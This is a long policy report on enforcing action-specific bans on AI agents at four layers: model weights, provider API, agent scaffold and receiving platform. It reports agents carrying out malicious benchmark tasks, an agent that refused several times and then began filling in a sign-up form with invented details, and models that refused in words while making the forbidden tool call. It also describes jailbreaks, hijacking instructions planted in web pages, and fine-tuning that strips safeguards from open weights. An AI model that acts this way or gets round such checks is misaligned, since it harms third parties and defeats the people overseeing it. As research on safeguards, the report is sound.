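# Where capability-specific bans on AI agents can be enforced

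## What is being banned, and the four places to stop it

A capability-specific ban on AI agents is a rule that forbids agents from taking one kind of action, such as buying tickets or opening accounts, without restricting their other uses. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a task in several steps, such as opening a page, reading it, filling in a form and pressing a button. Agents act directly on other systems, whereas earlier chatbots produced text and pictures for a person to use or ignore. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this as the important difference.

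Lawmakers and AI companies both write such bans. The US BOTS Act forbids using software to get around ticket sellers' purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission is now in court with Live Nation, Ticketmaster's owner, over how far the law reaches, according to *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (Houghton, 2026). The European Union forbids "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT's agent to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP, the US association for older people.

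An agent's action passes through several pieces of software before it has any effect, and different people control them. A ban works only if somebody along that route can recognize the forbidden action and wants to stop it. The four places to try are the model's weights, the provider's API, the scaffold and the receiving platform.

### From request to sale

Suppose a user types "buy two tickets for Friday's concert, at most $90 each." The program that receives this request is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, carries out the actions the model outputs and returns the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word for both the tools (a browser, a memory, a computer interface) and the code that connects them to the model. Whoever runs the agent is its operator. This can be the user herself, running a script on her laptop, or a company that sells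 the agent as a product.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how an agent works. First, the scaffold passes the request to the model, together with a list of the available tools and a description of each. For the strongest models, the request travels over an API, the interface through which a company (the provider) lets others use a model that stays on its own servers. The model then processes the request using its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. An operator can run such a model at home, so no API or provider is involved.

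The model's reply is a tool call, a structured request that the scaffold do something. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual for letting Claude models control a desktop, typical calls request a screenshot, a left click at a point on the screen, or the typing of some text. The developer's application, rather than Claude, performs each call in the browser, then takes a new screenshot and sends it back. This repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool. Buying the tickets takes many turns, in which the model finds the concert, picks the seats, types a name, enters a card number and presses the last button.

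The agent has bought nothing before that last click. The browser turns the click into a web request to the ticket seller, which is the receiving platform, the website or service where the agent's action takes effect. The sale happens only after the seller checks that the seats are still free, charges the card and records two seats against an account.

| Layer | Who controls it | What is visible there | What can stop there |
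| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The developer that trains the model; with open weights, anyone who has a copy | The text and images in the model's input | The tool call, if the model declines to make it |
| API | The provider | Prompts, page text or screenshots, and tool calls, across all customers | The model's reply, or a customer's whole account |
| Scaffold | The operator | One agent's full session, including page addresses, logins and the user's approvals | Any tool call before it runs, any tool, any site |
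| Receiving platform | The ticket seller | Web requests, account, card, number of seats, timing; no prompt and no model | The sale itself |

These methods differ in how reliably they stop an action. Training makes a model likely to decline but doesn't guarantee it. An instruction in the prompt not to buy tickets is weaker still. It lowers the rate of violations, but as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out, no mechanism prevents the action if the agent goes ahead anyway. Taking a tool away from the agent prevents every action that needs that tool.

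The provider can see much of what an agent is working on. OpenAI tells developers that its software kit sends page text or screenshots to OpenAI. In Google's *Computer use*, the API receives the user's prompt and a screenshot, then returns a suggested action, sometimes with a safety field. A provider can withhold that suggestion, but it can't undo a click the scaffold has already made, and it learns what the click did only from what the scaffold sends next.

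The scaffold is the best place for a mechanical check. One of OpenAI's sample programs lets the model take screenshots and left-click a single control, and rejects every other action. Commercial agent products already block categories of sites. But Claude can request several actions in one turn, and one batch can complete a multistep operation, so Anthropic warns developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action. OpenAI now recommends having GPT-6 Astra write scripts, where a single call may contain loops and conditions. A scaffold that asks for approval only once per turn might not detect the ticket purchase until after it has gone through.

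At the far end, the seller can turn a buyer away without knowing anything about models. *The bots are stealing the last human part of music* (Anderson, 2026) cites UK government research reporting that one ticketing platform blocked more than 40 million bot attempts in a month. The figure shows the scale of the bot traffic but not how many attempts got through.

One company can control several of these layers. A firm that trains a model, hosts it and sells a finished agent controls the first three. In other cases, unrelated parties control different layers, so the EU's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains.

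### The click that buys a ticket also buys a book

AI companies learned to enforce bans on chatbots, where the goal was to prevent harmful text. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that this method does not carry over to agents. They write the harm of content as h(out(a)), a function of the output alone. A piece of disinformation does the same harm whoever asked for it, so a classifier can learn to recognize it from labelled examples, and withholding the text prevents the harm.

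They also compare auth(*a*), the authority an action *a* uses, with *A*, the authority the user granted. The action oversteps when it uses any authority outside the grant (auth(*a*) ⊈ *A*). They add provenance, meaning whether the instruction came from the user or from text that somebody planted in a web page. Neither the grant nor the provenance appears in what the model writes.

When an agent buys the ticket with Anthropic's toolset, the output that completes the purchase can be just the command `left_click` and a pair of coordinates, such as 512 and 742. The same command at the same coordinates could buy a book on another site. A filter that reads only tool calls can't distinguish the two purchases. It also needs the screenshot, and has to work out from it what the agent clicked.

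Li and Zhao's conclusion that nobody can install action safety in the weights is too strong for the bans discussed here, because a model that is buying tickets usually receives an image of the ticket page. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, helps to separate missing information from a failure to use it. It pairs tasks whose harm is visible only on screen with harmless twins. Agents carried out the harmful versions. When the researchers added one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction, without changing the pages, harmful actions fell to between 1.1% and 22% for every general-purpose model. Two models built for computer use mostly ignored the sentence and still did the harm 71.6% and 50.7% of the time. So the general-purpose models could apply the rule, but had failed to notice from the screen that it applied. Better training may well fix much of that. GPT-6.1-sol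 at low effort carried out the harm in only 3.6% of cases while finishing 83.6% of the harmless twins.

Other facts never appear on any screen the agent loads. Enforcing a limit of four tickets per buyer, for example, requires knowing whether the same person bought four more through another account an hour ago. The seller might be able to work that out, but no amount of training would let the model do so.

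This affects where a rule belongs. *Regulating AI Agents* favors the model level for prohibited content, arguing that one intervention there is more reliable than overlapping safeguards from every downstream developer. For actions, *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) applies the rule at the point where the agent produces an irreversible side effect, and does not regulate the agent's reasoning. Li and Zhao would check each tool call, just before it runs, against a record of what the user has allowed. Their check suits a user who worries about an overreaching agent, but it does much less to stop a user who wants the forbidden tickets, because that user grants the authority and may well own the scaffold.

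### Where the effect falls

Platform-action bans cover actions that need a particular platform to complete them, such as buying a ticket, posting on a social network or opening an email account. The platform can enforce such a ban with an action check, a condition on the action that applies whoever or whatever requests it, such as a limit of four seats per verified person. But a platform that earns fees on ticket resales has some reason not to check closely who bought the tickets first. *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) describes professional brokers who buy large volumes of tickets the moment they go on sale and resell them through Ticketmaster, StubHub and SeatGeek, which charge service fees on each purchase.

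Scraping and computer intrusion are different because they can affect any of millions of sites. This report calls the rules against them open-web bans. The owners of those sites never agreed to enforce these bans, and many have nobody to do the work. The 2025 AI Agent Index, for which Leon Staufer and colleagues documented 30 agent products, found that the people who host web content can't verify or control agents' access to it. A concert ban works if a handful of sellers enforce it, but an operator can get around an open-web ban by choosing the sites that are least protected.

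A local ban forbids something that happens entirely on the operator's own machine, like making a forbidden image. With an open-weight model, there is no provider or receiving platform and the operator controls the scaffold, so the only remaining safeguard is whatever the developer did to the weights before releasing them. The *Singapore Consensus* attributes the steep rise in nudification and sexual abuse material partly to open models that made video deepfakes widely accessible, and partly to commercial providers without effective safeguards. Those providers could add safeguards today. Posting the image later is a platform action that a platform can block, but by then the image already exists.

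### Three operators

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) criticizes most writing on the governance of deployed models for asking whether a control is deployable but not "deployable against whom?" For capability-specific bans, that question has three distinct answers.

An operator that wants to comply with a ban needs a clear rule and a way to switch off the banned action. For a company whose shopping assistant may not buy concert tickets, blocking those purchases in its own scaffold is enough.

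Another operator means no harm, but their agent makes a mistake or an outsider hijacks it. OpenAI's early agent, Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs for the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler, AARP recounts; ChatGPT's agent now asks permission before a purchase. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) distinguishes errors such as misplaced clicks from cases where an agent pursues a harmful goal that the user never set, with no attacker involved. Attackers can hijack an agent because, as Anthropic warns, instructions on a web page or inside an image may override the user's own. In all these cases the operator supports the ban and will leave the safeguards on. Limiting the agent's tools helps a great deal here. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, points out that a model's bad tendency becomes a harmful action only if the agent has a tool for it.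 Who pays for a mistaken purchase is unsettled. Courtney Robinson of the open-finance company Akoya calls liability "wide open" in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026).

A determined operator, such as a broker whose income depends on getting the seats, can rewrite the scaffold, open new accounts, try a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) or move to an open-weight model. Shearer estimates that brokers and platform fees together add over $11 billion a year to the price of US live events, so there is money to spend on getting past a ban. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for controlling models in use and judged thirteen adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources and three against one with the resources of a state or a sophisticated criminal network. These ratings are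 one researcher's judgments, and they assume the model is used through a commercial provider. Ansari finds no shared monitoring for models run on home computers. Rescorla thinks it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users and would concentrate on its downstream effects.

### What counts as durable control

Durable control is enforcement that still works after those subject to it have had time to adapt. Four tests measure how much durable control a layer offers.

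The first consideration is how much it costs a broker to get round a control, compared with the profit from doing so. Let *m* be the broker's profit per ticket, *c* the extra cost per ticket of getting round the control, and *F* the one-time cost of finding a way. Breaking the ban on *n* tickets is profitable when *n*(*m* − *c*) > *F*. With made-up figures of $50 profit per ticket, no extra cost per ticket and $5,000 up front, the broker is ahead from the 101st ticket. A one-time cost therefore matters less as the number of tickets grows, but a control that raises *c* above *m*, perhaps by requiring a new verified person for every four seats, makes breaking the ban unprofitable at any volume.

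The second test is how long the enforcement lasts. Providers can update a hosted model every week, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them. The *Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If only the providers of closed models enforce a ban on a brand-new capability, it will hold back a determined operator for roughly that long. Open-weight models can probably fill in a checkout form already, so a ban on that enforced only by those providers would probably not stop such an operator even now.

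The places to enforce a ban also differ in how far one failure spreads. Most products in the AI Agent Index are built on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a jailbreak that works on one family can affect many products, though the provider's fix reaches them too. When somebody strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uploads the result, anyone can get a copy, and no later fix reaches those copies. A hole in one ticket seller's checks lets buyers through at that seller only.

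The last test is how much a ban harms permitted uses. Li and Zhao cite experiments in which models trained to resist injected instructions failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, against 3% for the same models without that training. Those defenses were aimed at hijacking, so the figures don't transfer directly to a ban on ticket buying. But Li and Zhao attribute the failures to models learning to react to surface cues, which could also happen under such a ban. In *SEAM*, too, the proprietary models did far less harm than the open-weight ones but left more of the harmless work undone. For a ban on buying concert tickets, the main measure is how many purchases of train tickets, books and museum bookings also fail.

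## Bans trained into the model's weights

A developer can build a ban into a model by training it to refuse the forbidden action, as OpenAI did with bank transfers. Every product built on the model inherits the refusal, and neither the operator nor the receiving platform has to do anything. But developers worked out refusal training on chatbots, which refuse by writing a sentence, whereas an agent has to refrain from an action such as clicking a button. And if the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can train the model further until it no longer refuses.

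### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a request for a phishing email about as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then add refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples.

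Developers start by training the model on examples of refusals. Each example pairs a request with the reply the developer wants, and training adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable. To ban concert ticket purchases, a developer would pair requests for concert tickets with refusals. The developer would also need to pair requests for train tickets and museum bookings with ordinary help, or the model might learn to refuse anything containing the word "ticket".

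Preference training comes next. The model writes two replies, *a* and *b*, to the same request, and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts these choices. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers *a* is

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a refusal that scores three points above a helpful answer has about a 95% chance of being chosen. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. In some versions an AI model replaces the person who chooses between replies. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) write in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* that most providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have used these two versions to teach models to refuse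 malicious, dangerous or illegal requests.

Training makes a model more likely to refuse banned requests, but the model may not refuse those that are unlike the training examples.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, recorded the internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt) of five open-weight models on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and a prompt's position along it partly predicts whether the model will refuse. Arditi and colleagues had reported in 2024 that a single direction of this kind controls refusal in chat models. Gupta and colleagues could reproduce that result only in part, so the single-direction explanation is probably too simple.

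### From the chat window to the browser

In 2024 two groups tested whether refusals learned in conversation still held when the model had tools. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, expanded to 440 by removing details or adding hints. One task tells the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. The tools are simulated, so no email is sent. Each task requires two to eight tools, and a written rubric gives credit for the steps completed, so an agent must carry out the task competently to get a high harm score.

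Among the models of that time, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks, GPT-4o 48.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%. Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2%. When the researchers rewrote a subset of the tasks as similar requests that needed no tools, refusals rose from 50.0% to 72.7% for GPT-4o and from 88.6% to 95.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single chatbot jailbreak, lightly adapted, cut Claude's refusals on the main test to 16.7%, and the agent then did the malicious tasks about as well as harmless ones. The same jailbreak had no effect on Llama 3.1 405B, which still refused about nine tasks in ten.

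Kumar and colleagues built the other 2024 test, BrowserART, for agents that work in a browser. It has 100 harmful behaviors, 77 of them set on 40 imitation websites. In 53 of the behaviors, the harm lies in the interaction, such as guessing someone's password or repeatedly clicking an advertisement to run up the advertiser's bill. The harm comes from a series of clicks that are each innocent, which makes these cases closer to a ban on actions than most of AgentHarm. GPT-4o attempted 12 of the 100 behaviors in chat and 74 as a browser agent. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11 and 10, so even then refusals did not collapse in every model.

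The logs show an agent acting on a request it had already refused, which is rarely a problem for chatbots. The agent, running on OpenAI's o1-mini, was told to open a TikTok account with invented personal details. It refused three times, started filling in the "Full Name" box with a fake name, then refused twice more. A refusal normally ends the matter in a chat, but an agent's scaffold may just prompt the model for the next step. If a model refuses with probability *q* at each of *k* independent steps, the chance that it acts at least once is 1 − *q*^*k*. With *q* at 95% and ten steps, that is about 40%. Real steps aren't independent, but a model that looks reliable on single replies can be much less reliable over a session.

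Kumar and colleagues tested two explanations for why the refusals weaken. Putting about 25,000 tokens of web page before each chat request raised harmful replies only for Gemini, and giving the models dummy tools made little difference. They hypothesized that developers hadn't included agent tasks in safety training.

Tests from 2025 found the same gap. In *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark of harmful tasks for web agents, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of the tasks its users asked for directly. An agent built on the open-weight Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused any, even when the request used abusive language. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the same model refused outside the agent.

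*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, September 2026) has the most detailed measurements. It tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm tasks under several conditions. In one, the model only chatted. In another, it was shown the tools it would need but told to answer in words. In a third, it was told to act. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused.

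| Model | Chat | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |

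A model's refusal rate in chat barely predicts its refusal rate when told to act, shown in the last column. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-12B differ by about three points in chat and by almost fifty when told to act. Size doesn't predict it either, since the larger Qwen and Gemma models did worse than the smaller ones. A system prompt describing the model as an agent had little effect by itself, but just making the tools available lowered refusals in all eight models. This is hard to reconcile with what Kumar and colleagues found for dummy tools. The results may differ because Rodríguez and colleagues included the exact functions each task called for, or because the hosted models of 2024 had received more training with tools.

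They also examined the models' activations, which still showed clearly that a request was harmful when tools were present. But the threshold for refusing was higher with tools, so at the same internal level of harmfulness, a model would refuse in chat and go ahead with tools. This differs from the failures in *SEAM*, where agents didn't notice a hazard on the screen. Here the request itself is malicious, and the model detects this but doesn't refuse. Training on agent sessions ought to be able to lower the threshold, though this experiment didn't try it.

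Gupta and colleagues isolated the same gap in a way that a low refusal rate can't distort. They wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law, grouped so that each request appeared once as plain chat and twice with tools. They then took only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to a forbidden tool call in the matching tool version:

divergence = (refused in chat, but forbidden call made with tools) / (refused in chat).

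Under ordinary prompting, the rate of forbidden tool calls ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Much of Command R's apparent safety came from making few tool calls of any kind. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It also called tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Gupta and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal by increasing the models' activations along the refusal direction. This nearly eliminated forbidden tool calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or spoiled the output. Restoring the signal to its level in chat removed between 13% and 90% of the forbidden calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling any tool. This method is therefore not selective enough to ban one kind of action.

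Adding explicit safety reminders to the system prompt cut the divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B, but barely changed it for Mistral-7B. The system prompt also affects frontier models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six and found that the choice of system prompt shifted the safety of tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points. Even with a prompt that stressed safety, the paper reports 219 cases in which a model refused in words but still attempted the forbidden call. Much of what looks like a ban in the weights therefore depends on text that the operator writes and can leave out.

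The low figures in the 2026 experiments come from open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and Rodríguez and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. The best hosted models are well ahead of these. GPT-6.1-sol's result in *SEAM* suggests that a developer who trains a model for agent work can achieve a low rate of harmful actions, at least when nobody is attacking the model.

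A harder problem for capability-specific bans is that these benchmarks mostly use visibly malicious requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues deliberately left out tasks with legitimate uses. But a capability ban would also have to stop harmless requests, such as buying two concert tickets or transferring money to a landlord. The developer has spent months training the model to fulfil such requests, and any sense of harm the model has learned will not help it recognise that they are banned. The finance tasks of Gupta and colleagues come closer, since one kind of forbidden call is an ordinary-looking transaction with a blank approval field. Still, none of these tests measures how reliably a model refuses a lawful purchase because of a rule, which is what a regulator would want to know.

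### What can be left out of the training data

Refusal training teaches the model not to use an ability it still has. A more thorough approach is to keep the model from acquiring the ability by removing the relevant text before pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a language model to list telltale terms from about 24,000 biology papers and other documents, then scanned the training data for documents containing two or more of those terms. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. The rest could go to a small classifier, trained on labelled examples to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

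They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list had caught during the last 50 billion tokens, when training concentrates on higher-quality material. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology exam that serves as a proxy for knowledge of the dangerous facts. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one and showed no loss in general abilities.

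Biology suits filtering because the dangerous knowledge is specialized, appears in a limited number of places and uses a distinctive vocabulary. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) finds that filtering builds durable safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrow topics within a science or simpler propensities such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. Casper and O'Brien also led *Deep Ignorance*, so they are partly judging their own method. Even in biology, the results depend on how developers apply filtering, and the survey cites one ineffective attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

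Completing a purchase has none of the features that make biology filterable. Words like "cart", "checkout" and "payment" appear in product reviews, help pages, web-shop code and novels, so filtering by a word list would remove a sizable part of the web. It also wouldn't remove the skill, because buying a ticket takes the same typing and clicking as booking a dentist appointment or renewing a library card. A model that can do those things can buy a ticket, even if it has never read about buying one.

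*Deep Ignorance* also found that the filtered models, which lacked the dangerous knowledge, could still use it when the researchers put it in the prompt. In biology, somebody has to find the right paper first. A web agent gets the information it needs from the seller's own page, which shows where to type the card number and which button says "Buy". Making a model incapable of buying would therefore mean making it incapable of using websites, and the ban would no longer be capability-specific.

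Bans on other actions fall in between. Removing nude and abusive images from a picture generator's training data is a sensible way to support a nudification ban, because the model's ability to produce such pictures depends on that data. Computer intrusion is harder to address this way. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

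### When anyone can retrain the model

A developer that keeps control of the weights can replace a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It could stop distributing the model, but copies already downloaded would still run.

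Because publishing a model's weights is irreversible, some developers delay it to give testers a chance to find problems first. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI, presents this process as an example for other releases to follow.

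Once the weights are public, ordinary refusal training does not last long. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning brings them back. A ban on purchases is especially easy to remove this way, because the model can already buy things and retraining only has to stop it from refusing.

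Tamper resistance is the amount of work it takes to undo a safeguard like this. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines it through a recovery time τ, the smallest number of training updates that brings the model's error on the forbidden task down to some threshold ε. Since an attacker can choose among methods, tamper resistance depends on the smallest τ over all the methods available. A safeguard that withstands one common attack still has low tamper resistance if another attack can undo it in ten steps.

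Tamper-resistant training tries to make τ large. In one approach, the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts make slow progress. Another approach, circuit breaking, trains the model to produce scrambled internal activations for forbidden material while keeping its activations for harmless material unchanged. Developers hope that both approaches leave no useful forbidden capability that later training could easily revive.

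Bans trained into a model's weights have a poor record of surviving fine-tuning. Developers of these defenses often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test them, according to Casper and colleagues, the best last several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. The few that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that some advanced methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

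Step counts can also make a defense sound stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A ticket broker would pay that once and recover it in the first sale or two. Most people wouldn't pay even that, because thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation.

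Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that later training has to teach the knowledge from the beginning instead of reviving it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on text related to biological threats and found that the models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training had achieved. Combining the filter with circuit breaking also helped when the dangerous information was in the prompt. But no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

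In October 2026 Rosati and colleagues challenged the main result. They start from the fact that different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, a model that multiplies two stored numbers gives 12 whether it stores 2 and 6 or 3 and 4. If training then adds 1 to the first number, the first version gives 18 and the second gives 16. The same change affects the two versions differently, even though they behaved identically and held the same information before it. A large network has very many such equivalent versions, and some learn a given task faster than others.

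The absence of dangerous information in a model guarantees slow recovery only if even the fastest-learning version of that model recovers slowly. Rosati and colleagues prove that there is no such guarantee in general by constructing a model whose internal representation contains no information about the forbidden task but which recovers it in a single update.

They then rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in an equivalent form, which takes little compute and no extra data, and fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates. The figures are averages over three runs, except those in the last column, which are medians.

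| Model | Accuracy on questions used in training | Accuracy on unseen questions | Updates to reach 60% in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The third row most weakens the case that filtering makes a model resist tampering, because the filtered model, once rewritten, learned the training questions as well and as fast as the unfiltered model. In the fourth row, a model that has read all the dangerous material looks more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account.

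That goes further than their table supports. On unseen questions, which are a better test of real knowledge than questions the model has just trained on, the rewritten filtered model still trailed by six points, down from almost fifteen. Three runs with a spread of about five points are too few to tell whether the remaining gap is real. Training for 293 updates on exam questions is also a different and much shorter test than 10,000 steps on biology text. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget. They do show convincingly that slow recovery under one attack doesn't mean recovery will be slow under the next. A month later, the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework still ranked data filtering among the most durable defenses available, which may be true, though partly because the other defenses are weak.

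None of this research would help enforce a ban on buying tickets, because nobody can filter that ability out. It matters for the local bans, such as those on making forbidden images, where the weights are the last safeguard. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse material involving children.

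Few developers say whether they have tested how well their models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025, one per organization, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Phi-4 and GLM-4.5. Only gpt-oss had published tampering tests, which OpenAI described in a separate paper. None of the ten sets of documentation mentioned tamper-resistant training, and six described some safety-related selection of training data, often in a sentence or two. Among image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes, only FLUX and Wan2.x had documentation that mentioned selecting data for safety, and none had published tampering tests. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them. But a regulator who wanted to rely on safeguards in released weights would have had almost no evidence of how well they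 resist tampering, except for gpt-oss.

### Who a refusal still binds

Most people never modify a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts potential misusers of open-weight models into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like the model developer's. Only the last three groups change the weights, so a refusal in the downloaded version will usually stop ordinary users. Downloading a version without the refusal takes no more skill, but they would have to look for one, and someone who idly asks an assistant for concert tickets is unlikely to do that.

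A trained refusal makes compliance the default for operators who want to comply. A small company that builds a shopping assistant may not know that a ban exists, but its assistant will mostly follow it anyway. The refusal also gives some protection when an agent makes a mistake or encounters a hostile web page designed to redirect it. However, fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards unintentionally, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer records should test afterwards whether the ban still works.

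Three developers could train a ban into most commercial agents without any operator having to change anything, because most of the products in the AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. All three keep the weights of those models on servers they control, so users can't retrain the models to remove the refusal. They would have to find a jailbreak, and the provider could watch the attempt.

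## Bans enforced at the provider's API

Every request to a hosted model and every reply passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can check both. It can also refuse a request, limit a customer or close an account without retraining the model. The operator can't switch these controls off, because they run on the provider's servers. But they only cover requests sent to that provider, so an operator can avoid them by switching to a competitor or an open-weight model.

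### Checking each request and reply

Providers check traffic mostly with classifiers, models that score text for one kind of content. An input classifier scores the prompt, and an output classifier scores the reply while the model is still writing it. If a score passes a threshold, the provider blocks the request or cuts the reply off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used one classifier of each type. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what the model may and may not help with. A language model turns the rules into example conversations, and the developers train the classifiers on those.

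A provider could ban concert ticket purchases the same way, with rules that forbid paying for concert seats but allow paying for train seats. But an output classifier can't judge a click without seeing the page. Anthropic had a similar problem with text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some jailbreaks produced replies that looked harmless when read without the prompt. They switched to an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. To judge an agent's click, such a classifier would also need a screenshot of the page.

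Reading every conversation with a second language model is expensive, and the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the main model computes anyway. By their estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The final score for those exchanges is

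0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination stops more jailbreaks than either does alone.

A probe that works while the model is still writing has to cope with conversations that start harmlessly. Each training example carries one label for the whole exchange, so two exchanges with the same innocent opening can have opposite labels. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position *t* in an example by

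exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵤ),

where *z*ₜ is the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens and the sum runs over all positions *u*. A position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the innocent opening hardly affects the training. Agent sessions pose the same problem, since looking through concert seats is the same activity whether the agent then buys two or just reports the price.

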